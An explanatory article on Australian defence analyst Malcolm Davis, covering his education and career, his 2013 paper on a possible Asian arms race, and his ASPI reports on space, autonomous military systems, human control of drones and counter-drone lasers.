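# Malcolm Davis: career, research and public commentary of an Australian defence analyst

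## Education and career: what the biographical notes record

Malcolm Davis is an Australian defence analyst who writes about defence strategy, Chinese military power, space and autonomous weapons. Since January 2016 he has worked at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank in Canberra. The web page for his ASPI report *Projecting power forward*, published on 3 November 2026, lists him as Senior Analyst in the Defence Strategy Program. Before ASPI he taught officers at a British staff college, worked as a civilian in Australia's Department of Defence and held a research post at Bond University in Queensland.

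The Australian government set up ASPI in 2001. The Org's *Malcolm Davis* reproduces the institute's description of itself as independent and non-partisan, with the tasks of informing the public on defence, generating new ideas for government and fostering strategic expertise. Its research programs now cover defence strategy, artificial intelligence, cyber and other technology, and national security. It also runs professional courses and a commentary website, *The Strategist*, for which Davis writes regularly. Critics have objected to its funding, which comes partly from corporate partners.

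Most of the public information about Davis's education and early career comes from biographical notes published by conference hosts and publishers. Such notes usually start from text supplied by the person they describe, so two that agree may have the same source. ISDP's *Malcolm Davis*, from the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm, and DKI APCSS's *Panelist Bio*, from a US defence department centre in Honolulu, match almost sentence for sentence. The fullest account is a speaker note on ASPI's events website. It differs in several places from Policy Forum's *Malcolm Davis*, an undated note on a public-policy website that still lists Davis's job title from his earlier years at ASPI.

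### Degrees and the doctorate at Hull

Davis took a bachelor's degree in politics at Flinders University in Adelaide, then two master's degrees in strategic studies, the study of how states use or threaten force for political ends. He earned one at the Australian National University's Strategic and Defence Studies Centre in Canberra and the other at Lancaster University in England. Only ASPI names Flinders and Lancaster. Policy Forum dates the Canberra degree to 1996, but the notes give no years for his other degrees, so it is not clear which master's came first.

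His doctorate, also in strategic studies, is from the University of Hull. Policy Forum gives the thesis subject as the revolution in military affairs (RMA) in Asia. The RMA is the idea that new technology, combined with new doctrine and organisation, can change how wars are fought. In the 1990s that technology was mainly information technology. ASPI's newer note gives the subject as maritime and naval capability development in Asia. These could easily be two descriptions of one thesis, since a study of how Asian navies were adopting information technology would fit both. The Org, a less reliable source because it aggregates company and staff profiles, describes a doctorate centred on the RMA in Asia, with a research focus on naval power. The term RMA has since gone out of fashion, which might be why the newer note omits it. None of the notes gives the thesis's title, year or supervisor.

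In the acknowledgements of his July 2001 Hull thesis, *Clausewitzian Future*, David Lonsdale thanked three fellow doctoral candidates at the university's Centre for Security Studies, Adam Baddeley, Malcolm Davis and James Kiras, for their "long discussions" (Lonsdale, 2001). The thesis was about the RMA, and its introduction is a fair guide to the debate Davis was working in.

That debate took shape after the 1991 Gulf War, though it had Soviet roots. In the mid-1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov wrote of a "military technical revolution" in computers, space surveillance and long-range missiles. The American admiral William Owens later proposed a "system of systems" to link sensors, command networks and precision weapons across all the services. The American writer Martin Libicki went further and imagined a mesh of sensors so dense that no crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft could escape it. In the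 most extreme version, which he called fire-ant warfare, swarms of small sensors would guide small projectiles to their targets or would themselves be the projectiles.

Lonsdale accepted that such technology would affect the conduct of war but doubted that it would change war's nature. Lonsdale relied on the strategist Colin Gray, who held that better weapons had not plausibly decided any modern war among great powers. Davis's arguments in those long discussions are unknown.

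Gray supervised Lonsdale, but he may not have supervised Davis, since Hull had other specialists who could have taken on the subject. One was Eric Grove, a naval historian who supervised Kim's Hull thesis, *Naval Strategy in North-East Asia*. That thesis sounds closer to Davis's topic, at least as ASPI describes it, than Lonsdale's does.

The acknowledgement also helps date the end of Davis's doctorate. By July 2001 he had been lecturing at the Joint Services Command and Staff College for about a year, and Lonsdale, who thanks "new colleagues" there in the same paragraph, had just joined him. If Davis was still a doctoral candidate then, he was writing his thesis while teaching full-time. That seems more likely, but acknowledgements can cover several years, and Davis could have submitted before he left Hull.

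### Teaching officers at Shrivenham, 2000–2007

A staff college is a school for mid-career officers. Its students are typically majors or their naval and air force equivalents, who have spent their first ten years or so with ships, squadrons or regiments and are about to move into headquarters jobs or larger commands. They learn to plan campaigns, work with the other services and write for senior commanders and ministers. They also study strategy, military history, international relations and defence policy, often for a master's degree. The Joint Services Command and Staff College, at Shrivenham in southern England, teaches officers of the Royal Navy, the British Army and the Royal Air Force together, along with civil servants and officers from other countries.

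Civilians employed by a university do much of the academic teaching there, and King's College London has a Defence Studies Department for this purpose. Geraint Hughes, for example, is a reader at King's who teaches at the college, according to his author note from the Royal United Services Institute in London. The note ends with a disclaimer that the opinions are not those of the college or the Ministry of Defence. Davis held the same kind of position, as a lecturer in defence studies, so he was a university academic in a military school and not a member of its military staff. There is no record of which courses he taught.

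Davis left the college in October 2007, according to every account that gives an end date. The sources differ on when he started. Policy Forum, ISDP and DKI APCSS give June 2000, while ASPI gives August. The difference is minor and may be explained by the college's move from Bracknell to Shrivenham in 2000. He could have been appointed in June and started teaching at the new site in August, but this is a guess.

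### The Department of Defence, 2007–2012

Davis then returned to Australia and spent a little over four years in the Department of Defence, first in Navy Headquarters and then in Strategic Policy Division. The fuller notes list his grades as APS-6 and EL-1, which are civilian grades. *Malcolm Davis*, an author note in the American foreign-policy magazine The National Interest, describes him as having "served in" the department, which could be read as military service.

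Davis's move from APS-6 to EL-1 (Executive Level 1) was a promotion from experienced analyst to junior manager, and left him well below the level at which officials decide policy. Australia's public service has six ordinary grades, APS-1 to APS-6, followed by two executive levels and then the senior executives. An APS-6 officer does research, analysis and drafting without close supervision and may look after a few junior staff. EL-1 is the first management grade. In a policy division, an EL-1 officer is usually called an assistant director and runs a small team or a defined area of work under a director.

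According to ISDP, Davis worked in the Strategy and Force Structure area of Navy Headquarters, which supports the Chief of Navy. Staff in that area plan the ships, aircraft and people the navy will need and make the case for them within the department. The Org lists him as a staff officer who contributed to naval concepts, which are papers on how a future fleet would operate.

The Strategic Policy Division works for the whole department. Its work includes the strategic guidance that the armed forces plan from, which covers what sort of conflict to prepare for, where, and how soon. The Lowy Institute's *Michael Shoebridge*, a profile of a former head of the division, gives some idea of the division's range. Shoebridge led the team that wrote the 2013 Defence White Paper, the government's main public statement of defence policy, and also administered the rules on defence exports. Davis had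 left by the time the White Paper appeared, and nobody credits him with a part in it. ISDP and DKI APCSS list two sections in which he worked, Strategic Policy Guidance and Strategic External Relations and Education.

The notes conflict on the dates of these two jobs. ASPI places Davis in Navy Headquarters at APS-6 until October 2010, then in Strategic Policy Division at EL-1 until March 2012. According to Policy Forum, he was already an assistant director at EL-1 in Strategic Policy Guidance in June 2009 and stayed in that job until August 2011. The two accounts therefore put him in different offices at different grades from June 2009 to October 2010.

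Policy Forum's version looks the better of the two because it is older, gives the section as well as the division, and leaves seven months at the end, from August 2011 to March 2012, for the second section on ISDP's list. ASPI's dates for the Navy job span exactly three years, October to October, and may be rounded. Both versions could still be right in a sense. Australian public servants often act in a higher position for long periods while formally keeping their old one, and Davis may have counted the same months in two ways. The sources also differ slightly on when he joined the department. ASPI gives October 2007, the month he left Shrivenham, and the other three give November.

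No outside record of Davis's years in Defence has turned up to check the biographical notes against. The notes describe jobs concerning the Australian navy, strategic guidance and external relations, and none connects this work with China. China's growing fleet was a large subject in Canberra at the time, but the notes don show that Davis worked on it as an official.

### Bond University, 2012–2016

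In March 2012, Davis moved to Bond University, a private university on Queensland's Gold Coast, as a post-doctoral research fellow. This is the first of his job descriptions to mention China. Policy Forum lists the fellowship as being in "China-Western Relations", within the Faculty of Society and Design, while ASPI lists it as being in Chinese military modernisation. "China-Western Relations" is probably the formal name of the post, since DKI APCSS and The National Interest also use it, and ASPI's wording is probably a description of his work there.

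Davis's time at Bond University is the best documented of his earlier jobs, because other people recorded it while he was there. The title page of *Arms Races, Security Dilemmas and Territorial Disputes in the East and South China Seas* (2013), a paper for a conference in Beijing on whether Asian military modernisation could become an arms race, lists him as an assistant professor at Bond. In *Korea Policy Dialogue* (2015), the Australian Institute of International Affairs, which hosted a meeting in Brisbane in December 2014 where he spoke on China's rise, introduced him as a postdoctoral research fellow. The Org lists both titles and mentions teaching duties, so he seems to have held both positions at once. He kept an honorary assistant professorship at Bond for some time after he left.

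Davis was also writing for ASPI well before he worked there. In the published version of the Beijing paper, from May 2014, he cites his own article in *The Strategist* on the air defence zone China had declared over the East China Sea.

### ASPI since 2016, and a change in stated interests

Davis joined ASPI in January 2016 as a senior analyst and has held that rank since. His older title was Senior Analyst in Defence Strategy and Capability, and his newer one follows the program's current name. ASPI has renamed its programs more than once, so the change probably reflects the institute's organisation rather than a new job. The rank is a research post that need not involve running anything. ASPI's *Job Ad* of October 2026, for example, listed "Senior Analyst or Head" as alternatives for a vacancy in another program.

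Davis's listed subjects have changed. Policy Forum's note describes his work as covering the modernisation of China's forces, Australia's defence policy and the make-up of its forces, the future of air and space power, and future technology and warfare more broadly. ASPI's newer note lists his broad fields as current and future warfare, space policy and security, and defence policy, and his current work includes air power, autonomous systems, space capability and defence strategy. Space, previously paired with air power, is now a separate field, and autonomous systems have been added. Chinese military modernisation now appears only in the description of the Bond fellowship.

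The notes in between are too general to show when this happened. DKI APCSS had Davis on a panel about norms of behaviour in space, yet its note gives his main interests as defence strategy, military technology and the future of warfare, without mentioning space. His publications are a better guide. In *China's space ambition*, an article from May 2020, Davis (2020) counted himself among "space policy analysts". *Malcolm Davis*, a page of the Australian online library Analysis & Policy Observatory (APO), lists two reports by him on space, followed by one on autonomous systems and a briefing paper on laser and microwave weapons.

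He has continued to write about China. The 2020 article is about the Chinese space program, and *Projecting power forward* begins its case for a longer-range Australian force with China's military expansion. Neither list of his interests includes naval power, although it was the subject of his first job in the Department of Defence and, according to one account, of his thesis.

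## Academic writing on China and Asian military modernisation

Davis's fullest known academic work on China is his Beijing conference paper on the risk of an Asian arms race, *Arms Races, Security Dilemmas and Territorial Disputes* (2013). Bond's East Asia Security Centre published it after peer review. The published text mentions events as late as April 2014, so the version he presented in June 2013 must have been rather different.

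Little other academic writing from before his ASPI years has turned up. While at Shrivenham he wrote a chapter, "Weapons of Mass Destruction", with Colin Gray, the strategist who supervised Lonsdale's thesis at Hull. It appeared in the first edition of *Strategy in the Contemporary World* (2002), a textbook by Baylis, Wirtz and colleagues. James Kiras, another of the Hull doctoral candidates, wrote the chapter on terrorism. The joint chapter makes it somewhat more likely that Gray also supervised Davis, but is far from proof. ASPI's speaker note mentions chapters in academic books without naming them, so there may be others.

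### What counts as an arms race

Davis began by distinguishing military modernisation from an arms race. He used the security scholar Ashley Tellis's definition of modernisation, in which a state improves its existing forces by acquiring new weapons, changing its doctrine and organisation, and training its people differently. A state can do this without a particular enemy in mind. In an arms race, two or more states buy weapons quickly in response to what the others have bought, which Davis called an "action-reaction" dynamic.

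He also quoted a stricter test from the British naval historian Geoffrey Till. According to Till, arms races usually involve two states, intense effort, high political tension and high stakes, and people regard them as races at the time. Rapid buying and states reacting to each other may be necessary, but there must also be an intention, "real or perceived", to use the new weapons against other states. A race can therefore start between countries that mean each other no harm.

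Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma. Suppose two countries face each other across a sea, and both depend on the shipping that crosses it. One buys six submarines to protect its trade. Its neighbour cannot be sure what they are for, since submarines that can guard shipping can also sink it, so it buys anti-submarine aircraft and some submarines of its own. The first country knows that its own purchase was defensive, so it takes the response as a sign of hostility and orders more. Both countries end up spending a great deal of money without becoming safer.

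Davis used Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler's definition of the security dilemma and thought it fitted two disputes especially well. In the East China Sea, China and Taiwan claim the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China calls the Diaoyu. In the South China Sea, China, Taiwan, Vietnam, Malaysia, the Philippines and Brunei have competing claims. In both places, rival ships and aircraft already operated close together near major trade routes and oil and gas deposits, and nationalism made it harder for governments to back down.

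He found that Asia had not had an arms race since the end of the Cold War. His wording varied on whether one might break out later. He wrote "quite possibly" in the introduction and that a race "appears increasingly likely" in the abstract, while in the conclusion he made the outcome depend on the regional security context. He gave no date or probability, so the paper is better read as a warning than as a firm prediction.

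### Spending, weapons and Beijing's reasons

Davis took his spending figures for Northeast Asia from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They are in billions of US dollars at 2010 prices and exchange rates, which removes the effect of inflation. The last column gives 2011 spending as a multiple of 2003 spending.

| Country | 2003 | 2011 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 52.0 | 129.3 | 2.49 |
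| Japan | 56.1 | 54.5 | 0.97 |
| South Korea | 20.2 | 28.3 | 1.40 |
| Taiwan | 8.3 | 8.3 | 1.00 |

China's spending grew by about 12 per cent a year on average, while Japan's shrank by almost 3 per cent over the whole period. China spent slightly less than Japan in 2003 and 2.4 times as much in 2011.

These numbers show a rapid change in the balance of spending, but they are poor evidence of an arms race. If Japan and Taiwan had been racing China, their budgets should have risen. They did not, which supports Davis's finding that no race had yet occurred. However, a country can react without spending more, for example by moving money from tanks to ships. A budget can also rise without being a reaction to another country. Davis cited Adam Liff and Andrew Erickson, who found that China's defence budget had grown roughly in line with its economy. He also quoted Desmond Ball's 2008 warning that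 most countries in the region would soon have to replace weapons bought in the late 1980s. Replacement on that scale could look like a race even if no country was reacting to another.

Davis saw the clearest evidence of action-reaction in Vietnam, because it had ordered six Kilo-class submarines since 2009, along with frigates, coastal missiles and fighter aircraft. Yet his chart for Southeast Asia shows Vietnam's budget falling from $7.1 billion in 2007 to $2.7 billion in 2011, then rising to $3.8 billion in 2013. He did not explain the fall. The chart combines figures from two organisations, so a difference in counting may account for some of it.

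Davis was at least as worried about the types of weapons China was buying as about how much it was spending. Many were for anti-access and area denial, which means keeping an enemy's forces out of a region or restricting what they can do inside it. China calls this "counter-intervention" and aimed it mainly at American forces. Davis described the effort in terms of two island chains. The first runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and the second lies farther out in the Pacific and includes Guam, where the United States has large bases.

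China had long-range missiles to keep American forces at a distance. These included the DF-21D, a ballistic missile for hitting ships at sea. China was developing others that could reach Guam, and in January 2014 it tested a hypersonic glide vehicle, a warhead that manoeuvres at very high speed after a rocket launches it. Satellites and uncrewed aircraft would help find the targets. Closer to China, quiet submarines with anti-ship missiles would threaten any ships that got through. Davis saw a serious weakness in China's ability to hunt submarines, where the United States and its allies were much stronger. He thought China was starting to correct this with listening devices on the seabed and new frigates.

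China was also building aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, which could help it seize disputed islands. Japan was acquiring large helicopter carriers and F-35 fighters, forming an amphibious force, and putting a radar station on Yonaguni, 150 kilometres from the Senkakus. A retired Japanese general said the amphibious unit was meant to retake the islands if China attacked them. His statement is better evidence than the budgets that Japan was reacting to China, because it links a particular force to a particular threat. The Philippines had similar fears but much less money, and Davis thought its best course was closer ties with Japan and the United States.

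Davis also set out how Beijing justified its build-up. In its 2013 defence white paper, China said that it had to protect its national unification, territory and development interests. It complained that the American "rebalancing" of forces towards Asia had made the region tenser, and accused Japan of "making trouble" over the islands. Davis called China's modernisation "understandable", because the country had long sea and air approaches to defend, growing interests overseas and a great deal of obsolete equipment. But he thought its neighbours had good reason to be wary, given its assertive conduct and how little it disclosed about its intentions. His view follows from the security dilemma, in which both sides can have honest reasons for what they do.

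### The revolution in military affairs as a cause of racing

The second half of the argument draws on the revolution in military affairs, which was, by one account, the subject of Davis's doctorate. By his definition, such a revolution had to give a decisive advantage to whoever fully exploited it. Among the region's other states, he thought only Singapore, Australia, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were well placed to build the networked forces it called for.

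The scholar Andrew Tan had described China's approach as "counter-RMA" (RMA stands for "revolution in military affairs"), a way to defeat other countries' networks. Davis thought one could equally call it an "RMA with Chinese characteristics", a phrase from Jacqueline Newmyer, because China was preparing to attack satellites and computer networks but also studying America's wars and building a networked force of its own. If he was right, China would come to depend on the same kinds of systems it was learning to attack.

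Davis judged that cyber and space weapons together posed the greatest risk of a destabilising arms race in the region, though he expected competition in ships, aircraft and missiles to continue as well. A force that relies on satellites for navigation, communication and targeting loses much of its strength when they fail, so its opponent has good reason to develop cyber weapons, electronic jamming and counterspace weapons, which disrupt or destroy satellites or their services. The force that depends on satellites then has to protect them, and may want similar weapons. Because states keep their cyber programs secret, neither side can tell how advanced the other's are, and each is likely to assume the worst.

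He was also concerned that a government might send an uncrewed aircraft where it would not risk a pilot, and that the other side might be quicker to shoot it down. Japan had warned that it might shoot down Chinese drones entering its airspace around the Senkakus, and China had replied that it would regard this as an act of war. Davis wrote of a possible "depopulation of the battlespace", an early sign of the interest in autonomous forces that he later pursued at ASPI.

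This part of the paper is plausible but hard to test. Published budgets reveal little about secret programs, and Davis gave no example of an Asian state building a cyber or counterspace weapon in response to a neighbour's.

Till had already given reasons to doubt that an arms race was under way. In *What Arms Race?* (The Diplomat, 2013), he compared Asia with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Most Asian countries, with exceptions such as China, Singapore and India, were spending a far smaller share of their national wealth on defence than Britain and Germany had. Their leaders seldom talked of getting ahead and avoided naming the countries they were arming against. Naval technology was also changing more slowly. The battlecruiser HMS Invincible was revolutionary when it entered service in 1909 but obsolescent by the time the Germans sank it in 1916. Till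 could think of no modern equivalent.

Davis cited this article for its warning that modernisation could still become a race, but he did not answer its point about technology. Till's case is strong for ships, which take years to build and serve for decades, but Davis worried mainly about networks and the means of attacking them, which can change much faster. Till's point about reticent leaders looked weaker two months later, when China's white paper criticised Japan by name.

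### Advice on the Defence White Paper

Between the conference and the paper's publication, Davis applied much the same reasoning to Australian policy. In November 2013 China declared an air defence identification zone over much of the East China Sea, including the disputed islands. A government demands that aircraft identify themselves in such a zone, which usually extends well beyond the country's own airspace. Davis responded on 4 December with an article for The Strategist, *China's ADIZ gambit and the real 'China choice'* (2013).

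He argued that China would need control of the air over the islands if it chose to seize them, and that the zone would help it prepare. He also saw the zone as a test of Japan and the United States. If they backed down, China might declare a similar zone in the South China Sea, where the Russian Su-35 fighters it wanted to buy would help enforce it.

From this Davis concluded that Australia's 2013 Defence White Paper had been too optimistic about China. He wanted the next one to be more direct about the risks of a powerful and assertive China, and to have the Australian Defence Force (ADF) plan for a wider range of conflicts, including one in the South China Sea. That would require more maritime power and longer-range ships and aircraft, particularly ones that could challenge China's counter-intervention weapons. He doubted that Force 2030, the expansion plan Australia had announced in 2009,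 would be enough. He also called for "significantly increasing defence spending", and warned that a mismatch between strategy and funding could end in a "train wreck" for the ADF.

The article is less balanced than the paper. Longer-range Australian forces would be a reaction to China's, and by Davis's own account of the security dilemma, Beijing could see them as a threat and respond. He did not discuss that risk. His advice could still be right, since a country that holds back while a hostile neighbour arms may end up worse off. But it depends on judging China's intentions to be dangerous, and in the paper Davis treated them as uncertain.

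He returned to the subject a year later in his Korea Policy Dialogue talk, "The Asian Strategic Outlook". In its short summary, the Australian Institute of International Affairs adds only that he discussed China's growing tensions with the United States, so it is unclear whether he repeated the arms-race argument.

### How the forecast has fared

Spending has since moved in the direction Davis feared. SIPRI (2026) estimated that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025, 7.4 per cent more than the year before. Japan's spending rose by 9.7 per cent to $62.2 billion and Taiwan's by 14 per cent to $18.2 billion, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet that reported SIPRI's data. The rise across Asia and Oceania was the largest since 2009, according to StratPost's *SIPRI*. These figures are not directly comparable with those Davis used, because SIPRI has since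 replaced its older data and the yen has lost much of its value against the dollar. Even so, Japan's and Taiwan's budgets, which were flat in his table, are now growing quickly.

Chinese missiles also reach farther than those Davis described. He was concerned about Guam, but in June 2026 a Lowy Institute report found that China could strike Australia directly. The new DF-27 missile has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, according to US military figures in the South China Morning Post's *China's direct strike threat to Australia is 'growing', think tank report finds* (2026). The Lowy report did not assess China's intentions.

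Davis was broadly right that China's neighbours would arm themselves more heavily. It is less clear that the result is an arms race by Till's stricter test. Japan's military spending in 2025 was 1.4 per cent of its economy, the highest share since 1958 but below the world figure of 2.5 per cent.

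## Reports for ASPI on space, autonomous systems and directed energy

At ASPI, Davis has written less about whether Asia is in an arms race and more about what Australia should buy. Since 2018 he has written, as sole author, three reports on space, one on autonomous systems, a short paper on directed-energy weapons and a report on projecting force abroad. APO also lists *Agenda for change 2022*, ASPI's guide for the government elected that year, under his name.

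### Satellites and launch sites

The first space report came out in February 2018. In The Strategist's *Australia's future in space* (2018), Davis summarised its argument that small, cheap satellites and quick launches would make Australia less dependent on other countries.

*The Australian Defence Force and contested space* (Davis 2019) examined how China and Russia could disable the satellites that Australian and American forces rely on. Davis wrote it under a contract with the Department of Defence, his former employer. The most familiar anti-satellite weapon is a missile fired from the ground, which China used in January 2007 to destroy an old weather satellite 863 kilometres up, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris in orbit. Since debris endangers the attacker's satellites too, Davis expected China to rely more on jamming, lasers, cyberattacks and satellites that can manoeuvre close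 to others. China could pass off such a satellite as a repair craft until a war began. He feared a "space Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack that would leave American and allied forces "deaf, dumb and blind". He proposed supplementing a few large satellites with many small Australian ones and keeping replacements ready to launch, so that an attack would achieve less. He called this a "high–low" mix and later applied the idea to drones. He opposed Australian anti-satellite missiles but wanted to keep the option of ground-based jammers and lasers, though these would add a little to the competition he had warned about in his Beijing paper.

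Davis (2023), in *Australia’s north and space*, argued for launching satellites from northern Australia. The Northern Territory Government, which stood to gain from a launch site, helped pay for the report. A rocket starts with the eastward speed of the ground beneath it, which is about 465 metres per second at the equator and falls with the cosine of the latitude. At Nhulunbuy in the Northern Territory, 12 degrees south, it is about 455 metres per second, against 411 at Cape Canaveral in Florida, 28 degrees north. Davis called this a "huge natural advantage", but the extra 44 metres per second is small compared with the roughly 7,800 metres per second at which a satellite in low orbit travels. A northern site saves more fuel when launching satellites that must stay above the equator, because a rocket launched farther from the equator burns more fuel to turn its path. It has no such advantage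 for polar orbits, for which Davis pointed to southern Australia. He also urged the government to resume work on a national space policy, which had stalled.

### The case for cheap autonomous systems

In *Aligning for advantage*, Davis (2025) applied the same preference for many cheap machines to the whole ADF. The December 2025 report starts with Australia's strategy of denial, which aims to deter an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Davis considered the ADF "world class" in quality and experience but too small for this task, with too few fighters, warships, submarines and ground vehicles to fight a major power for long. More crewed ships and aircraft would cost too much, and Australia has only a small workforce to crew them. He therefore wanted robotic and autonomous systems with artificial intelligence (RAS-AI) to supply the numbers.

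Davis borrowed the term "precise mass" from Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Armed forces used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many crude ones. Horowitz argues that cheap guided weapons, commercial technology and inexpensive satellites now let many countries field accurate weapons in large numbers.

Davis criticised Australia for buying uncrewed systems much as it bought crewed ones, in small numbers and at high cost. His main examples were the Ghost Bat, a Boeing jet drone that flies alongside crewed fighters, and the Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine made by the American company Anduril. He supported both as the high end of a high–low mix but wanted far more low-cost systems alongside them.

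Defence had begun to buy cheap drones. In August 2025 it announced the purchase of 300 from Australian companies for A$1.5 million, or about A$5,000 each, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*. The Ghost Shark production contract is worth A$1.7 billion, more than a thousand times as much, so Davis was right about where most of the money was going.

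His claim that autonomous systems would supply numbers cheaply is harder to assess because he gave neither the size of the fleet he wanted nor the price of the machines in it. The small attack drones that the army tried out in its 2025 exercises can fly only 20 kilometres, while the sea and air approaches to northern Australia are thousands of kilometres across. A drone that can patrol them needs more fuel, a bigger airframe and better communications, which push its price towards that of the high-end systems.

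Davis's budget figures come from the government's 2024 investment plan, which included A$16.4–21.4 billion for autonomous systems over the ten years to 2033–34. Only A$640 million of that, or 3 to 4 per cent, had been approved. This was less of a problem than it sounds, because governments usually approve projects one at a time over the life of such a plan. The figure was also already out of date when Davis used it, since the Ghost Shark contract alone is worth more than two and a half times the approved sum.

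The 2026 plan commits $22 billion over the decade to uncrewed systems and counter-drone defences, according to Defence Connect's *Embracing our autonomous and uncrewed future*. Because the total includes counter-drone defences, it may not be much of an increase. Davis, commenting alongside Hughes and Stewart (2026) in *NDS 2026*, welcomed the greater spending on both.

### Six recommendations and the Ukrainian model

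Davis made six recommendations:

1. Design, test and buy a high–low mix of autonomous systems quickly, for all three services.
2. Update the guidance. The ADF's joint concept for such systems and the navy's strategy date from 2020 and the army's from 2022, while the air force has none of its own. Davis wanted a single joint concept, revised every two years along with the National Defence Strategy.
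3. Build an "ecosystem" in which the armed forces, companies and researchers continually improve the machines.
4. Work with the United States and Britain through AUKUS, the three countries' defence pact. Its second part, on advanced technology, covers so many fields that Davis wanted to narrow it to autonomy, long-range strike, and air and missile defence.
5. Spend more on defences against drones, especially electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons.
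6. Be ambitious about how to use autonomous systems in battle.

The model for the third recommendation is Brave1, a Ukrainian government hub that links drone makers with funding, expertise and front-line units. Developers test their products in combat and revise them based on the results, and military units choose equipment from an online marketplace that Davis compared to Amazon. Brave1 aims to cut research and development to a few months or even weeks. Davis contrasted it with the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, Australia's defence innovation body, which prefers more mature technology and funds small numbers of prototypes. He wanted the accelerator to take more risks and accept more failures.

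Davis also wanted to replace autonomous systems often instead of maintaining them for decades, updating hardware in days or weeks and software in hours. He asked whether Australia might set up a joint or "whole-of-nation" organisation for this, similar to Ukraine's separate drone service.

Brave1 depends on testing its products in war, an opportunity Australia lacks. Ukrainian soldiers find out within days whether a drone can survive Russian jamming. Australian exercises are a poorer test because the opposing side is only playing a role and safety rules limit what it can do. In an accompanying Strategist article, *ADF autonomous warfare*, Davis conceded that Australia's circumstances are "very different" but thought the rapid cycle could still work there. He did not say what would replace combat testing. The marketplace and the greater tolerance of failure would be easier to copy.

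### The 2035 scenario and the drone wall

Davis illustrated his aims with a scenario set in 2035. An F-35A fighter leads a flight of Ghost Bats over the Arafura Sea, north of Australia. Ghost Sharks track enemy submarines, and a swarm of smaller underwater drones closes in on one of the submarines. On a nearby island, robotic vehicles resupply special forces, and reconnaissance drones find targets for armed drones and rocket artillery.

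At headquarters, an AI that Davis called a "silicon commander" tests possible decisions against incoming intelligence and advises the human commanders. It also manages the crewed and uncrewed forces "at machine speed". Commanders who can reject the AI's advice still cannot check thousands of orders a minute as it issues them. Davis described the underwater swarm's logic as "human-supervised but machine-driven", but this leaves unclear how much the people at headquarters would decide.

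His main practical proposal is a "drone wall" across Australia's northern air and sea approaches. Ghost Bats would patrol farthest forward and take on enemy aircraft, missiles and drones. Behind them, a larger number of cheaper drones would carry sensors and missiles. Crewed F-35A and F/A-18F fighters would form the inner layer, and ground-based air defences would protect important sites in the north. Uncrewed boats and submarines could support the wall. Davis took the idea from Ukraine, which uses massed drones against Russian forces along a land front.

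The order of the layers is odd. If cheap drones are attractive because a country can accept losing them, one might expect them to go in front of the Ghost Bats. The cheaper drones may lack the range, but Davis did not explain the choice.

He also relied on commercial satellites in low orbit to connect the machines. His 2019 report had warned that China might attack such satellites at the start of a war. The military communications system he had in mind would use satellites in several orbits, which would help, but he did not discuss how the wall would work if most of its links failed and the machines had to either stop or carry on without their operators.

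### Human control

Davis wrote that Australia's existing practice always keeps people "on the loop", meaning that they supervise a system that acts by itself and can intervene. He called this focus on legal and ethical requirements "understandable". Truly autonomous systems would need more oversight, he wrote, with people either on the loop or "starting the loop", which he defined as directing a system to undertake an action. He considered the focus on trusted autonomy and international law "unavoidable", but wrote that it combined with caution about the technology to slow the large-scale purchase of autonomous systems. He concluded: "The challenge is to accelerate progress while still meeting those obligations."

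Someone on the loop can stop an attack that is going wrong, but someone who only starts the loop may be unable to intervene. Davis accepted both arrangements if they met Australia's obligations, but did not say which weapons would need which kind of control or how many machines one person could supervise. In tests completed in July 2025, a single operator controlled two Ghost Bats. Supervising a swarm would be far harder. In his introduction, Davis described autonomous systems as working with "only minimal human oversight". His article for The Strategist omits the legal and ethical duties and criticises Australia's "overly cautious attitude to experimentation".

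It is also unclear what meeting those obligations would involve. A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, imagines a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to give advice. The Defence Department's AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, adherence to its principles and proportionate controls, but neither the policy nor published doctrine specifies what the commander should check in that time. The policy is newer than Davis's report, but if no such standard existed in 2026, there was none when he wrote. Australia was also not among the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

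The same contributor asks whether AI systems that help choose targets need a new legal review whenever their makers update the underlying model. International law requires countries to review new weapons before using them. If updates to a weapon's software also need a review, it would be hard to make them within hours, as Davis wanted. This is probably the most direct conflict between the fast updates he planned and the duties he accepted, and he did not address it.

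Aina Turillazzi, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, agrees with Davis in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* that Australia should not slow its adoption of AI. She argues that late deliveries are dangerous because they tempt the forces to rush unfinished systems into use. But she wants "decision advantage with brakes". Systems that advise commanders would have a slow mode for crises that demands stronger evidence and shows how uncertain the AI's conclusions are. Australia would also publish a list of what it will not automate, so that other countries are less likely to assume the worst.

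Davis's report has no equivalent of these safeguards. It does not discuss escalation, the misidentification of targets or automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. These could occur together in a crisis. A forward drone might misidentify a patrol aircraft as an attacker, the AI at headquarters might recommend shooting it down, and a hurried commander might agree. The other side could then retaliate before either government knew what had happened. The omission is surprising because Davis's earlier academic work had considered how uncrewed aircraft could start a clash. The report's focus on what to buy and how fast partly explains it, but slow modes and identification checks are cheaper to design in at the start than to add later.

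### Lasers and the cost of a shot

Davis argues for more counter-drone spending because a defender who fires expensive missiles at cheap drones will run out of missiles or money first. He quoted Andreas Schwer, head of the Australian company EOS, on the alternatives. The last column applies Schwer's figures to an attack by 100 drones, with one shot at each.

| Weapon | Cost per shot | Cost for 100 drones |
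|---|---|---|
| Missile | $500,000–1 million | $50–100 million |
| Rocket | $15,000–25,000 | $1.5–2.5 million |
| Cannon round | About $150 | About $15,000 |
| Laser | $1 | $100 |

Davis quoted Schwer without mentioning that EOS sells laser weapons. A dollar might cover the energy for a shot, but not a share of the laser's purchase price. If a laser cost $50 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, stopping the first 100 drones would cost about as much as using the cheaper missiles, and the savings would start with the next attack. A full comparison would also include the launchers and radars that missiles need. Assuming one shot per drone understates the cannon's cost most, since gunners normally fire many rounds at each target.

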